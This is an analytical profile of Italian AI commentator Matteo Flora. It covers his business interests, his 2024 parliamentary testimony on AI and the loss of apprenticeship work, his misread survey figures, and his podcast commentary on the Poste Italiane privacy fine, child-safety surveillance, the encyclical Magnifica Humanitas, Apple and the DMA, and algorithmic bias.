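# Matteo Flora on AI ethics, bias and the social risks of automation

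## Who Matteo Flora is and where he states his views

Matteo Flora is an Italian entrepreneur, adjunct professor and broadcaster who explains technology and its regulation to a general audience. He founded The Fool, a company that works on corporate reputation, and is a partner in 42 Law Firm. He presents a weekly programme about artificial intelligence on the Italian news channel TgCom24 and "Ciao Internet!", an online series about technology policy. His public views on AI concern jobs and training, surveillance, biased automated systems, the power of large technology firms, and the possibility that AI escapes human control. He has presented these views to members of parliament, newspaper interviewers and his own viewers, in much more detail on some occasions than on others.

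### Roles and businesses

The fullest account of Flora's career is his own profile at the start of *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra Intelligenza Artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (2024). He submitted this text when he testified in January 2024 before the labour committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Italian parliament. Besides The Fool and 42 Law Firm, the profile lists three companies that he co-founded: The Magician, which does advocacy and crisis management; LT42, a legal technology business; and 40 Degrees, an influencer marketing agency. It also records that he was then president of PermessoNegato, a non-profit association that supports victims of non-consensual pornography, and had co-founded the Hermes Center, an Italian organisation for transparency and digital rights.

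Some of this information is more recent than the rest. Trieste Next's *Matteo Giovanni Paolo Flora*, a speaker biography for a science festival panel on Saturday 27 September (which makes the year 2025), still lists him as founder of The Fool and partner in 42 Law Firm. The Org's *Matteo Flora*, a business directory entry, calls him founder and board director of The Fool and lists the same three smaller companies, but it is undated and weak evidence of his current roles. The evidence for his presidency of PermessoNegato goes only as far as January 2024. The Trieste biography omits the role, but this proves little because the biography is only three sentences long.

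The Hermes Center lists Flora as a founding member, a status that cannot lapse. The page is plainly old, since it names him as chief executive of The Fool and gives a contact on Skype, which Microsoft closed in 2025. It confirms that he helped found the organisation but doesn't show whether he is still active there.

The same old page describes The Fool as a developer of software for online reputation, moderation and intellectual property protection. By 2024 Flora was calling it a "customer insight" company, and by the time of the Trieste panel its field had become "narrative governance". The labels change with the market, but the work seems to be finding out what the public thinks of a client and helping the client respond.

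His teaching has also shifted toward AI. In January 2024 he listed his subjects as corporate reputation, cybersecurity and data-driven strategy. Less than two years later, AI, which he had already discussed in public, made up most of his teaching. According to the Trieste biography, he teaches AI and superintelligence safety at the European School of Economics, a private business school, generative AI at the design school IAAD, and corporate reputation at the University of Pavia.

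These are all adjunct posts. An Italian *professore a contratto* teaches a course under contract and does not hold a permanent chair. None of the biographies lists research by Flora on the safety of AI systems, which is no criticism, since his work is to explain. When he makes a technical claim about what AI can or will do, it is usually as reliable as the research behind it, so readers should look at that research before his title.

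### Commercial interests

Flora earns money in several of the fields he comments on. He told the deputies that part of his experience came from training companies in the use of generative AI. In the same testimony he urged companies to invest in continuous training for their staff, a type of service he sells.

His other businesses are less directly related to the subject. Flora has stakes in both crisis consulting and law firms, and a company may want both services when it accuses a competitor of misusing personal data or faces such an accusation. New legal duties for businesses that use AI also tend to create work for lawyers, but it is unclear from his biographies whether 42 Law Firm does much of that work.

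When Flora's advice would bring business to his own firms, it needs support from people who do not sell the same thing. The advice may still be right, since companies may well need to train their staff, whoever offers the courses. He also described himself to the committee as someone affected by AI, a teacher and communicator in professions it now puts under pressure.

### Outlets and audiences

The outlet Flora controls most fully is "Ciao Internet!", a YouTube series for which he picks the subjects. In 2024 he described it as a video series, already some years old, about the algorithms and rules that govern the internet, machines and people. The Trieste biography calls it the first Italian podcast on technology policy. That claim is promotional and hard to check, as is his description of the series as well followed, for which he gives no number.

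On television, Flora reaches viewers who were not looking for technology policy. He presents a weekly programme on TgCom24, the all-news channel of Mediaset, Italy's main commercial broadcaster. The programme is now titled "Intelligenze Artificiali - In mezzo a noi" ("Artificial Intelligences - Among Us"), and he was already presenting it when he testified. The listing for TgCom24's *Intelligenze artificiali* (2024) shows him hosting the entrepreneur Simona Voglino Levy on 3 February 2024, and TgCom24's *Puntata dell'8 febbraio* (2025) pairs him with Walter Quattrociocchi, a professor of computer science at Sapienza University in Rome. The format has stayed the same since, with Flora and a guest discussing one topic.

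A new season began on 5 September 2026 with an episode on public spending, according to TgCom24's *Torna la nuova stagione di "Intelligenze Artificiali"* (2026). The Italian state publishes nearly all its accounts, but few citizens can make sense of them, and the guest, Domenico Gagliardi, had founded a website that tries to make them readable. Forgione's *Approfondimento su intelligenza artificiale e Pubblica Amministrazione* (2026) announced an episode for 5 December with Mario Nobile, the head of the agency that writes the guidelines for AI in Italian public offices. The episode's topics included digital assistants that answer citizens at any hour, software at the national social security institute that reads incoming mail and sends it to the right office, and how these tools affect the daily work of public employees.

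Flora states his aim for the programme most directly in an interview with the television site TvBlog, published on 4 September 2026, the day before the season opened. In the headline, he sums up the programme as showing that progress "can be an opportunity". He words this carefully, without promising that progress will turn out well. In *Matteo Flora in esclusiva a TvBlog*, the interviewer, Desideri (2026), gives a reason why viewers might need such a programme, arguing that events now move too fast for people to digest, so somebody has to guide the public through them. Desideri also warmly endorses Flora as the right person for the job.

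The episodes only partly support the headline. Readable public accounts and better-sorted mail are modest, believable opportunities. Another season, listed under TgCom24's *Intelligenze artificiali*, had episodes on authenticity in the age of AI, AI in schools, and whether AI is stealing work from people in creative jobs. That last topic isn't framed to reassure the audience. The programme seems to cover threats as readily as uses, which fits the cautious "can be" better than it fits an advertisement for technology.

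Flora edited a weekly page on artificial intelligence in the newspaper Il Riformista. He presented it in January 2024 as the first of its kind in an Italian national daily. The Trieste biography does not mention the page, so this role, like the one at PermessoNegato, was last confirmed in 2024. The page would have reached newspaper readers interested in politics, a smaller and more specialised audience than a news channel's. Neither his biographies nor the broadcaster's notices give audience figures for any of the three outlets.

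### What each kind of source can show

Flora's positions survive in forms of very different quality, and the differences affect how firmly anyone can attribute a view to him.

The parliamentary text is the best of these sources. It has a date and a single named author, develops its arguments over several pages, and includes footnotes with the sources of his figures. The heading reads "full version", so he may have delivered a shorter one aloud. The closing date gives the wrong year, 2023, and a sentence about building human values into AI is followed by a string of question marks, which may be an editor's query left in by mistake. At the end, Flora asks the deputies to work out which part of the speech generative AI had written.

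It is a good joke for the occasion, but it complicates a close reading of the text. Flora signed the whole document and presented it as his perspective, so its main claims can fairly be attributed to him. But he may not have chosen the exact wording, which weakens any argument based on why he used one word rather than another.

Newspaper interviews, by contrast, are recent, and in them Flora answers questions he might not have picked himself. They record what he was prepared to say on a given day, but an editor has usually cut the answers and written the headline. A TvBlog headline had Flora describing progress as an opportunity. Ten days later, the newspaper Leggo headlined its interview with him *L'IA non ci sterminerà, ma ci renderà inutili un contratto alla volta* ("AI won't exterminate us, but it will make us useless one contract at a time"). The two statements are compatible, since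 a technology can offer opportunities to some people while it takes contracts away from others. The headlines probably differ because the two outlets wanted different things from him, not because he changed his mind.

Episode notes are the weakest evidence of Flora's views. A note of one or two lines shows that he covered a topic, when, and with whom, but seldom what he concluded. A title phrased as a question doesn't show his answer, and when there is a guest, even a firm statement may be the guest's. For example, Flora interviewed Brando Benifei on television about proposed changes to the EU's AI law, which Benifei had helped steer through the European Parliament as a member. The interview shows that Flora thought the changes worth an episode with one of the law's negotiators, but not that he shares Benifei's opinion of them.

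### The terms of the debate

A handful of technical terms recur in what Flora says, and some have a looser meaning in everyday speech.

**Algorithmic bias** is systematic error in an automated system that treats some groups of people worse than others. For example, if a company trains a program to rank job applicants using its own past hiring decisions, and those decisions favoured men, the program can learn that preference without anyone writing it down and then apply it to every applicant. Random mistakes that affect everyone alike are faults, but they are not bias in this sense.

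**Alignment** means making an AI system act in line with human goals and intentions, which is close to how Flora defined it for the deputies. Superalignment is the same task once the system is more capable than the people who supervise it. This is difficult because a supervisor who cannot follow a piece of work cannot reliably tell whether it is good. Flora's definition of superalignment also includes "our ethical and moral values", which makes the problem harder. A system might do exactly what its owner intends and still do wrong if the owner's intentions are bad, and people disagree about values in ways that engineers cannot settle.

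**Superintelligence** is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. A system that outperforms people at only one task, such as playing chess or reading medical scans, does not qualify.

Catastrophic risk here means the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Headlines tend to merge the question of whether AI could kill us with the question of whether we could lose control of it, but they are separate, because losing control need not involve any deaths. By September 2026 the subject had reached the general Italian press. Il Post's *L'intelligenza artificiale potrebbe ucciderci tutti?* ("Could artificial intelligence kill us all?", 2026) says that the possibility is remote but that people will discuss it more as AI grows more powerful and autonomous.

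The **AI Act** is the European Union's 2024 law on AI, which sets duties according to the risk a system poses. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places heavy obligations on systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Many ordinary uses carry few duties or none. Flora cited the act to the deputies in January 2024 as a model for continuous monitoring of AI, after the EU's institutions had agreed on its content but before they had formally adopted it.

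## Jobs and training: his January 2024 testimony to the Italian parliament

In September 2023 the labour committee of the Chamber of Deputies opened an inquiry into how AI, mainly generative AI, would affect Italian jobs. Hearings began with the labour minister on 26 October and continued until June 2024. The committee's final report, approved in March 2025, lists Flora among the witnesses of 10 January 2024. A professor of labour law, a computer scientist and an association concerned with the copyright of artists whose work trains AI also testified that day.

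Most witnesses at the inquiry were less alarmed than the newspapers. Dagnino (2024), in *Intelligenza artificiale e mercati del lavoro*, a review of the hearings, counted 80 witnesses by April and found that the dominant view among them was that mass unemployment was unlikely. Several expected job losses in particular trades, such as call centres, translation and dubbing.

Flora began his testimony with a remark by the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, who had told reporters that she was worried because the human intellect now "risks being replaced". He agreed with her about the danger but thought it was already present. Half of his testimony explains why, and the other half is about superalignment. He did not predict mass unemployment.

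### Digital interns and the lost apprenticeship

Flora took his central image, of AI systems as "digital interns", from Stefano Quintarelli, an entrepreneur and former member of parliament who had used it in a blog post that month. Quintarelli calls them interns because they are useful and versatile but make mistakes, so somebody has to supervise and correct them. He also gave evidence to the committee, in March.

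Flora argues that digital interns do the work that firms used to give to beginners. Beginners did that work badly at first and acquired professional judgement as their seniors corrected them. Flora quotes his business partner Massimo Giacomini, who says that people learn in only two ways, from kicks in the backside and from falling on their faces. If AI takes over the beginners' tasks, they have fewer chances to learn in either way. Flora concludes that AI can replace the process that produces human judgement, even though it cannot yet fully replace the judgement itself.

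A trainee in a small law firm, for example, might spend her first year looking up past rulings, summarising case files and drafting routine supply contracts. In one draft she copies a termination clause from an older contract. The partner strikes it out because this client depends on a single supplier and could not survive if that supplier left suddenly. She could have found the clause's wording in a book, but the correction teaches her to ask what a client cannot do without. After enough such corrections she catches these errors herself, and some years later she is correcting other people's drafts.

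Suppose the firm instead buys an AI system that does all three tasks in minutes. It produces the same unsuitable clause, and the partner strikes it out as before. The client gets an equally good contract, probably for less money, but no junior lawyer learns from the correction. The firm notices the loss only when the partner retires and it needs someone else to catch the clause.

This can happen even if the firm keeps all its staff and only stops taking on trainees. The argument should therefore be tested against hiring figures, since layoff figures could miss the effect.

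Flora's case would be stronger if he explained why a firm that sees the problem coming still has an economic reason to do nothing. It can hope to hire experienced lawyers whom other firms have trained. Trainees' routine work used to cover part of the cost of training them. Once AI does that work more cheaply, the firm bears the full cost, and a competitor may get the benefit if the trainee leaves.

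One objection to Flora's argument is that trainees could learn by finding any mistakes digital interns make. The law firm could have its trainee check the AI draft before the partner sees it. Whether this would work depends on how much people learn from checking compared with doing. A beginner who has never drafted a contract may not see what is wrong with a fluent AI draft. Flora offers no evidence on this, although much of his argument depends on it.

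The argument also assumes that AI stays at roughly the level of an intern. Flora tells the deputies that throughout this half of his speech he is assuming systems less capable than people in many fields. If AI also acquired the partner's judgement, the firm would no longer need a successor to her. The worry would then be whether the trainee had any work left, which is closer to his later remark about people becoming useless "one contract at a time".

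### The survey figures

Flora cited figures from two surveys and a range he attributed to the United Nations as evidence that the change had already begun. None of these figures is about entry-level jobs, and he misread some of them.

He said that 37% of American business leaders had replaced workers with AI in 2023, and that "a further 44%" expected layoffs in 2024. Both numbers come from *1 in 3 companies will replace employees with AI in 2024*, an online poll of 750 people that the careers website ResumeBuilder commissioned in November 2023. The respondents were mostly managers, directors and owners, with household incomes of at least $75,000, at companies with more than ten employees.

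The 37% refers only to companies that already used AI, which were 53% of the total, so about one in five of all companies reported replacing anyone. The 44% refers to companies that used AI or planned to by 2024, which were 77% of the total. That is about a third of all companies, which matches the "1 in 3" in the title. These conversions are approximate because ResumeBuilder elsewhere describes all 750 respondents as working at companies that used AI or planned to. The two groups can also overlap, since a company that cut staff in 2023 could expect to cut more the next year, so the 44% is not a "further" group. In both figures, a company that replaced one person counts the same as one that replaced a thousand.

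Flora then named customer service (62%), summarising meetings or documents (57%) and research (52%) as the kinds of work most affected. In the poll, these percentages describe how companies that were not yet using AI planned to use it. They do not measure any effect on workers.

He handled the second survey better. For *The State of AI at Work* (2023), the software company Asana surveyed 4,546 office and other knowledge workers in the United States and Britain in July 2023. On average, they thought AI could replace 29% of their tasks. Flora correctly presented this as the employees' own estimate. He added that the effect is greatest in office and administrative work, but the survey cannot show this because it included no other kind of worker. The estimate is also weak evidence about jobs, because someone who hands over 29% of their tasks may spend the time on the rest.

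The testimony has no footnote for the range attributed to the United Nations, 19.6% to 30.4%. NBC Philadelphia's *Recent data shows AI job losses are rising*, a reprint of an article by the business channel CNBC, gives the same range as the share of the world's employed people who do white-collar and clerical work, and Flora describes it in much the same way. The range is the size of a group of workers, not an estimate of how many of them AI could replace. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) reports a later, more relevant estimate by the UN's labour agency that generative AI could affect a quarter of jobs, most of which the agency expected to change rather than disappear.

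Flora probably found his main figures in the CNBC article, which contains all of them. PYMNTS's *AI Can Replace 'Work About Work' Tasks, Business Survey Says* dates that article to 16 December 2023, less than four weeks before the hearing. The CNBC article does not include the 62%, 57% and 52%, so he must also have had another source for ResumeBuilder's results. In the article, ResumeBuilder's own career strategist, Julia Toothacre, warned that the poll might not reflect business in general, because many small and traditional companies had not taken up the technology. Flora did not pass on this warning, which applies especially to Italy, where small firms dominate the economy and, as Dagnino reports, lag in adopting AI.

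Flora said at the end of the speech that generative AI wrote part of it, so the word "further" may be a model's mistake rather than his. But by his own account, the supervisor of a digital intern is supposed to catch such mistakes.

### Evidence on entry-level jobs

Much better evidence has appeared since the hearing. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate, and measured employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

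Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

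The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, not because young workers there left or lost their jobs more often than before. This closely fits Flora's argument. On this evidence, he was right to worry about beginners, but layoff figures were the wrong evidence to cite.

In a summary of their research, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can get from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentorship. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew in those that rely on tacit knowledge. If firms increasingly value knowledge that people can gain only through practice, but give fewer people the chance to practise, they are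 heading for the shortage that Flora described. But payroll records cannot show whether the young people who were hired learned less than earlier trainees did, or whether those who missed out found experience elsewhere.

It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. Fortune (2026) lists rival explanations, including higher interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and remote work. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo attributes the trouble to a labour market with little hiring or firing, which hurts newcomers most regardless of AI.

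Brynjolfsson and colleagues have reasonable answers to most of this. The gap hardly changes when they account for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Slok's explanation is harder to dismiss, because most new workers in jobs that require a degree start at 22 or later, so any hiring freeze affects those jobs more. But the researchers found a similar gap in jobs that need no degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

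The evidence is weakest on education. Young workers' employment fell by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to about 9 points. Allowing for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8, which is small enough to be due to chance. The market for young graduates may have weakened for other reasons, or AI may mostly affect the jobs graduates do, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers do not claim to know which, and they describe their results as early indicators rather than proof of cause. Some differences between the groups also predate ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

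Other economists have found little sign that AI has affected overall employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three studies from 2025, by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues, that found no widespread decline in exposed jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a working paper titled *Large language models, small labor market effects*. Such results are evidence against the broad claim that AI is already removing jobs across the economy. They are weaker evidence against the claim about beginners, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample and a large fall in their employment barely moves the average.

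All the payroll evidence is American. If small Italian firms adopt AI more slowly, the same pattern could appear in Italy later or in a weaker form. Flora gave the deputies no Italian figures to help them judge this.

### Reskilling and education

Flora's main remedy is reskilling, or retraining workers whose tasks technology changes or removes. He wants courses that teach people to work alongside AI and that develop a new outlook and broader skills as well as technical ones. He argues that companies have been passive consumers of talent and should now invest in continuously training their staff. He also wants universities and professional courses to teach how AI works together with its ethical and social effects.

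He does not say what any of this would cost, how companies and the state should divide the bill, or which workers should come first. He proposes a national forum, the "States General of AI", to bring AI specialists together with experts in ethics, philosophy and the social sciences. Its agenda would include finding and allocating the money.

The bigger difficulty is that reskilling, which suits people who have one trade and need another, doesn't really fit the problem Flora described. The trainee in the law firm never acquired a first trade, and a course cannot easily replace years of corrections on real contracts. She needs a firm willing to hire her and let her make mistakes, which might take subsidised apprenticeships or an agreement to reserve some tasks for juniors. Flora asks the deputies how new professionals are supposed to gain experience, but he doesn't answer the question. He says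 that learning by trial and error must make room for new methods, without describing any.

According to Dagnino, all the witnesses, including trade unions, academics and companies, shared Flora's view that training and reskilling were central. That eases the concern that Flora was recommending a service he sells, though it does not show that the training works. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose advice the committee summarised in its final report, would also strengthen workers' bargaining power so that they share in the savings from AI. In his testimony, Flora treats adaptation almost entirely as a matter of skills and does not discuss who gains from the change.

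He is even vaguer about schools. In his testimony he speaks of educating "future generations" but does not say at what age the teaching should start or what it should replace in the timetable. The listing for his television episode on AI in schools does not give his view either.

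## Surveillance, biased systems and the power of large technology firms: cases from his podcast

Flora told the deputies little about who gains power from AI, but he says more about it on "Ciao Internet!". In May and June 2026 he devoted several episodes to companies and governments that gather data or control systems other people depend on. The episode notes on Audible (2026) are longer than the television listings and include his arguments as well as his topics.

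### The Poste Italiane fine

Millions of customers use BancoPosta and PostePay, the banking and payment apps of Italy's postal company, Poste Italiane. In April 2024 the company began requiring customers with Android phones to give the apps access to data about the phone. AGCM (2025), Italy's competition and consumer authority, found that the apps stopped working for anyone who refused. Those customers could log in three more times before they were locked out, according to CyberInsider's *Italy fines national postal service $14.7M over invasive data collection*.

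The apps contained ThreatMetrix, a commercial fraud-detection tool. It checked which other apps the customer had installed and which were running, and the companies used the data to build a risk profile of each device. The check has a legitimate use, because a list of installed apps can expose malicious ones that put a fake login page over the bank's own and record what the customer types. But the same list can also show that somebody uses a gay dating service, manages diabetes or looks up prayer times.

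The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, received 140 reports and 12 formal complaints, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. On 17 April 2026 it fined Poste Italiane €6.62 million and PostePay €5.88 million and ordered them to stop. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026) lists the provisions they broke, including requirements to collect no more data than necessary, have a legal basis for collecting it, inform customers and assess risks in advance. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Poste Italiane S.p.a* (2026) ranks the larger fine second among 322 in finance, insurance and consulting. Together, the two fines equal only about 0.1% of the €11.99 billion in revenue that AGCM recorded for 2023.

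Flora's episode title asks whether this was fraud prevention or surveillance, and in his notes he leans towards surveillance. He stresses the Garante's principle that a legitimate aim does not justify every means, so the need for secure payments does not make every kind of data collection necessary. He also warns of "function creep", in which controls pile up until a system built against fraud makes permanent surveillance normal. Many banks use similar software, and he argues that they will have to redesign it if the decision survives the appeals.

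Poste Italiane (2026) replied in a press release that it used the data only against fraud and malware, as the EU's payment services directive (PSD2) requires, and that the Bank of Italy had recognised this. The detailed rules under the directive do require payment companies to look for signs of malware when customers log in. In February 2026 a regional administrative court had annulled AGCM's earlier fine of €4 million over the same system. According to Poste, the judges found the system fully legitimate and saw no commercial motive behind it.

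But AGCM had accused Poste of an aggressive commercial practice, and a company with no commercial motive can still collect too much data. GDPR Enforcement Tracker attributes the excess to how Poste had configured ThreatMetrix, which suggests that a narrower setting was possible. If so, the duty to look for malware isn't enough to clear Poste.

Flora's worry about function creep goes further than the case supports. The usual sign of function creep is that data collected for one purpose is later used for another. The Garante objected that Poste collected more data than its original purpose required, which is a different problem and simpler to fix.

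Poste also argues that the Garante acted too late. Digital Policy Alert's *Garante for the Protection of Personal Data opened enforcement proceedings* dates the first request for information to April 2024 and the formal notice to April 2025, a year before the fine. If judges accepted this argument, they could annul the decision without ruling on surveillance. Flora was therefore right to make his conclusion depend on the appeals.

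### Child safety and Section 230

Flora is also wary of surveillance meant to protect children online, a cause few people would oppose. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but generally not the platform.

Some courts have allowed lawsuits despite the law by separating users' posts from the company's own conduct. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed how fast the user was moving, after their sons died in a speeding car. The parents objected to the product's design, not to anything a user had published. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court let a mother sue over videos of a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her ten-year-old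 daughter, who died attempting it. The judges held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech.

Flora warns that, with such rulings, child protection can become cover for mass surveillance. A company liable for harm to children has reason to find out which of its users are children, and it cannot do so without checking the adults too. If it asks for identity documents, it builds up a store of them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed identity photos that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age.

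The rulings need not lead to surveillance. The company can remove a dangerous filter without identifying anyone, and doing so protects users of every age. Age checks can also reveal less than a passport does. In July 2025 the European Commission presented a design for an app that lets people prove they are over 18 without telling the website anything else about themselves. Italy is among the countries testing it. By the principle Flora draws from the Poste case, the aim is legitimate and the dispute should be about the means. The word "cover" also implies that somebody wants the surveillance for other reasons, which needs separate evidence.

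### The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching), on 15 May 2026. Leo XIII had issued *Rerum Novarum*, on the condition of industrial workers, exactly 135 years earlier. The Vatican presented the new text on 25 May. According to The Next Web's *Pope Leo’s first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology*, Leo XIV treats AI as this generation's industrial revolution. He argues that without enforceable limits, AI will deepen inequality and concentrate power in a few firms. He also asks states to "disarm AI", meaning to stop using it for purely military and economic interests.

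In an episode the next day, Flora pointed out that Leo applies the idea of the "universal destination" of goods to patents, algorithms, platforms, infrastructure and data, and describes the technology giants as private actors with more power and resources than many governments. Flora reads the encyclical as "regulatory soft power", an attempt to shape the rules by persuasion. He says its vocabulary draws more on EU law than on Vatican tradition, citing the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle content, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which makes the largest platforms open up to competitors.

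Others read it in much the same way. The Next Web reports that people in finance and government were studying the text as an analysis of technology regulation. Benanti (2026), a Franciscan friar who writes on the ethics of technology, denies in *Protezione dell’uomo e regolamenti* that it is a document of spirituality. He sees its subject as who holds computing power and what they use it for. He draws attention to paragraph 107, where Leo argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough if the people who control the systems choose the values.

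Flora is least convincing on the vocabulary. The universal destination of goods is an old Catholic principle that the earth's resources are meant for everyone and that private property has to respect this. John Paul II had already discussed the ownership of know-how and technology under that heading in *Centesimus Annus* (1991). Extending the principle to algorithms and data is new and could have large consequences, but Leo did so from within the Catholic tradition, so his conclusions may resemble EU law without coming from it.

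Catholic commentators have a broader objection. InfoVaticana's *Magnificent Humanitas* (2026) insists that AI is only the setting of the encyclical and that its true subject is man. At the official launch, the theologian Anna Rowlands said that the encyclical applies the Gospel's vision to the cultures of AI, warns of a culture of power that is reshaping work, family, education and politics, and asks for power to be shared (*Discorso di Anna Rowlands*, 2026). A religious text can have a regulatory purpose, so Flora's reading still holds as long as he doesn't offer it as the whole meaning.

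The likely effect of this soft power is less clear. Papal documents have no legal force outside the Church, as The Next Web points out, although the Vatican has diplomatic influence in parts of Latin America, Africa and South Asia that the AI Act does not reach. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft responded with formal expressions of respect, which required nothing of them. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took part in a public conversation at the launch and argued that AI laboratories cannot steer the technology alone. The Vatican was addressing the industry with one of its leading firms on stage, which The Next Web took as a sign that Leo was siding with one camp in the existing debate.

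### Apple and the US government

Flora returned to concentrated power twice in the following weeks, each time sceptical of the official explanation. On 3 June he discussed an order, signed by President Trump the day before, that set up a confidential process involving the National Security Agency to identify the most advanced AI models and give the government up to 30 days of access before their public release. Companies take part voluntarily. Flora accepts that the security concern is real, since such models may be able to find weaknesses in software. But he objects that which models qualify would depend on unpublished tests, and that officials would choose the "trusted partners". If that label helps a company win contracts, he argues, market pressure will make the scheme compulsory in practice.

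This forecast about incentives is plausible, but his contrast with Europe is too simple. He says that the AI Act controls how AI is used, through general rules based on risk and rights. Much of it does, but the law also puts duties on the companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, regardless of how those models are later used.

A week later he turned to Apple, which had announced that several features of its new Siri assistant would not reach iPhones and iPads in the EU any time soon and had blamed European rules. Flora called the excuse a farce. The features work on Macs in Europe, which he took as a sign that Apple was being selective and faced no unavoidable technical limit. He also cited a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who said that the DMA does not forbid anyone from launching a product.

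The Mac is weaker evidence than Flora suggests, because the Commission has applied the DMA's special duties to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to the Mac's. If those duties were Apple's reason for holding the features back, one would expect the features to appear on Macs. Flora is right that Apple chose how to comply, but the law may well have influenced that choice.

### The "next Cambridge Analytica"

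Flora's most sweeping claim about surveillance is that the next Cambridge Analytica scandal has already begun. Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that worked for Republican campaigns in the 2016 US election. Facebook had allowed outside developers to collect data about their apps' users and those users' friends. A researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality quiz to gather data on as many as 87 million Facebook users and passed it to Cambridge Analytica. The public learned the full story in March 2018.

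Nobody had to break into Facebook to get the data, though people often describe this as a theft, as Annex Sociology Podcast's *The Cambridge Analytics Scandal* does. According to Cassandra Crossing's Italian newsletter *Il balletto di Cambridge*, around 1,400 companies and researchers had this kind of access. Only one caused a scandal, and little is known about what the others did with the data.

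Flora made his claim to Mario Moroni on the podcast *Il Caffettino*. The available account is a machine-written summary on Lara Notes, which condenses more than an hour of conversation into five minutes and in places refers to Flora as a woman. It is reliable enough to show the general direction of his argument, but not his exact words. According to the summary, Flora believes that everyone's data is flowing to a few large collectors. He names Palantir, an American company that makes data-analysis software for governments and businesses, and mentions targeted narratives and manipulation by algorithms. He expects people to notice only when it is too late.

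The history gives him some support. Kogan collected the data about four years before the scandal became widely known, so a similar abuse could be under way now without the public knowing, but the delay is not evidence that one is. The original case involved a dataset, a company that broke the terms on which Facebook had shared it, and a political client. Flora identifies nothing comparable, and a warning that people will recognise the scandal only afterwards is very hard to disprove. He also mixes two dangers when he mentions Palantir. Software that helps a government search its own records raises questions about surveillance, whereas Cambridge Analytica became notorious for trying to change votes.

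It probably did not change many. De Stefano (2018), in *Post-democrazia e Gamification ai tempi del “Dataismo”*, argues that large-scale data has transformed propaganda by making it possible to profile people's emotions. But Britain's data protection authority found that people within the company doubted the accuracy of its predictions. Puglisi (2018), in *Chi ha paura dei big data?*, suggested that commercial persuasion may deserve more concern than political persuasion. He also noted that the process begins when users give up some privacy in return for a personalised service. That choice is less meaningful when refusing means losing access to a bank account, as Poste's customers found.

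Flora knows the subject from practice, since part of his business is influencing how large groups see a company. In the same interview he apparently said that shaping a narrative means shifting the perceptions of whole masses, not changing one person's mind. He is therefore well informed about how the methods work, but because he sells them, he also has a reason to believe they are powerful.

His answer to the danger is European law. According to Lara Notes, he concedes that strong individual rights may be one reason Europe comes second in technology, and he accepts the delay if people end up better off. He also says that platforms act against abuse only when they face a real risk of fines or other losses. His example is PermessoNegato, which he says handles 3,500 cases of non-consensual pornography a year, while the police record about 500. These figures fit his point that many victims never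 go to the police, which makes pressure on the platforms more important. They do not measure how much crime the police miss, because an appeal for help is not the same as a police complaint.

### Algorithmic bias and Daniela Tafani's critique

Flora has said very little on record about algorithmic bias itself, so assigning him a position would be guesswork. The Poste case involved automated risk profiles, but his notes cover how much data the companies took, not whether the profiles treated some groups worse than others. His general approach to harmful technology is clearer. He relies on legal limits and on authorities that enforce them, and he has since told Leggo that AI needs stricter control.

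Daniela Tafani, a political philosopher at the University of Pisa, is much less confident that oversight can repair such systems. She is criticising the AI industry and the academic field of "AI ethics", not replying to Flora. She argues that discrimination is built into statistical systems because they judge a person by patterns found among other people. In her view, "AI ethics" serves the firms by treating discrimination as a defect that better design could remove, which draws attention away from whether anyone should be allowed to use the system at all.

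Simple arithmetic supports part of her argument. Suppose a bank's anti-fraud system checks 1,000 phones in each of two groups of customers, and malware has infected 100 phones in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups the system catches 80% of the infected phones and half of its alarms are correct, so it looks equally accurate for everyone. But it raises false alarms on 80 of the 900 clean phones in group A, or about 9%, and on 160 of the 800 in group B, or 20%. A customer with a clean phone is therefore more than twice as likely to be falsely accused in group B as in group A.

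No programmer put prejudice into this system. As long as infection rates differ between the two groups, engineers can equalise the false alarms only by letting the system catch a smaller share of infected phones in one group, or by making its alarms more reliable for one group. A regulator can decide which of these differences the bank must avoid, but the bank cannot avoid all of them unless the system makes no mistakes.

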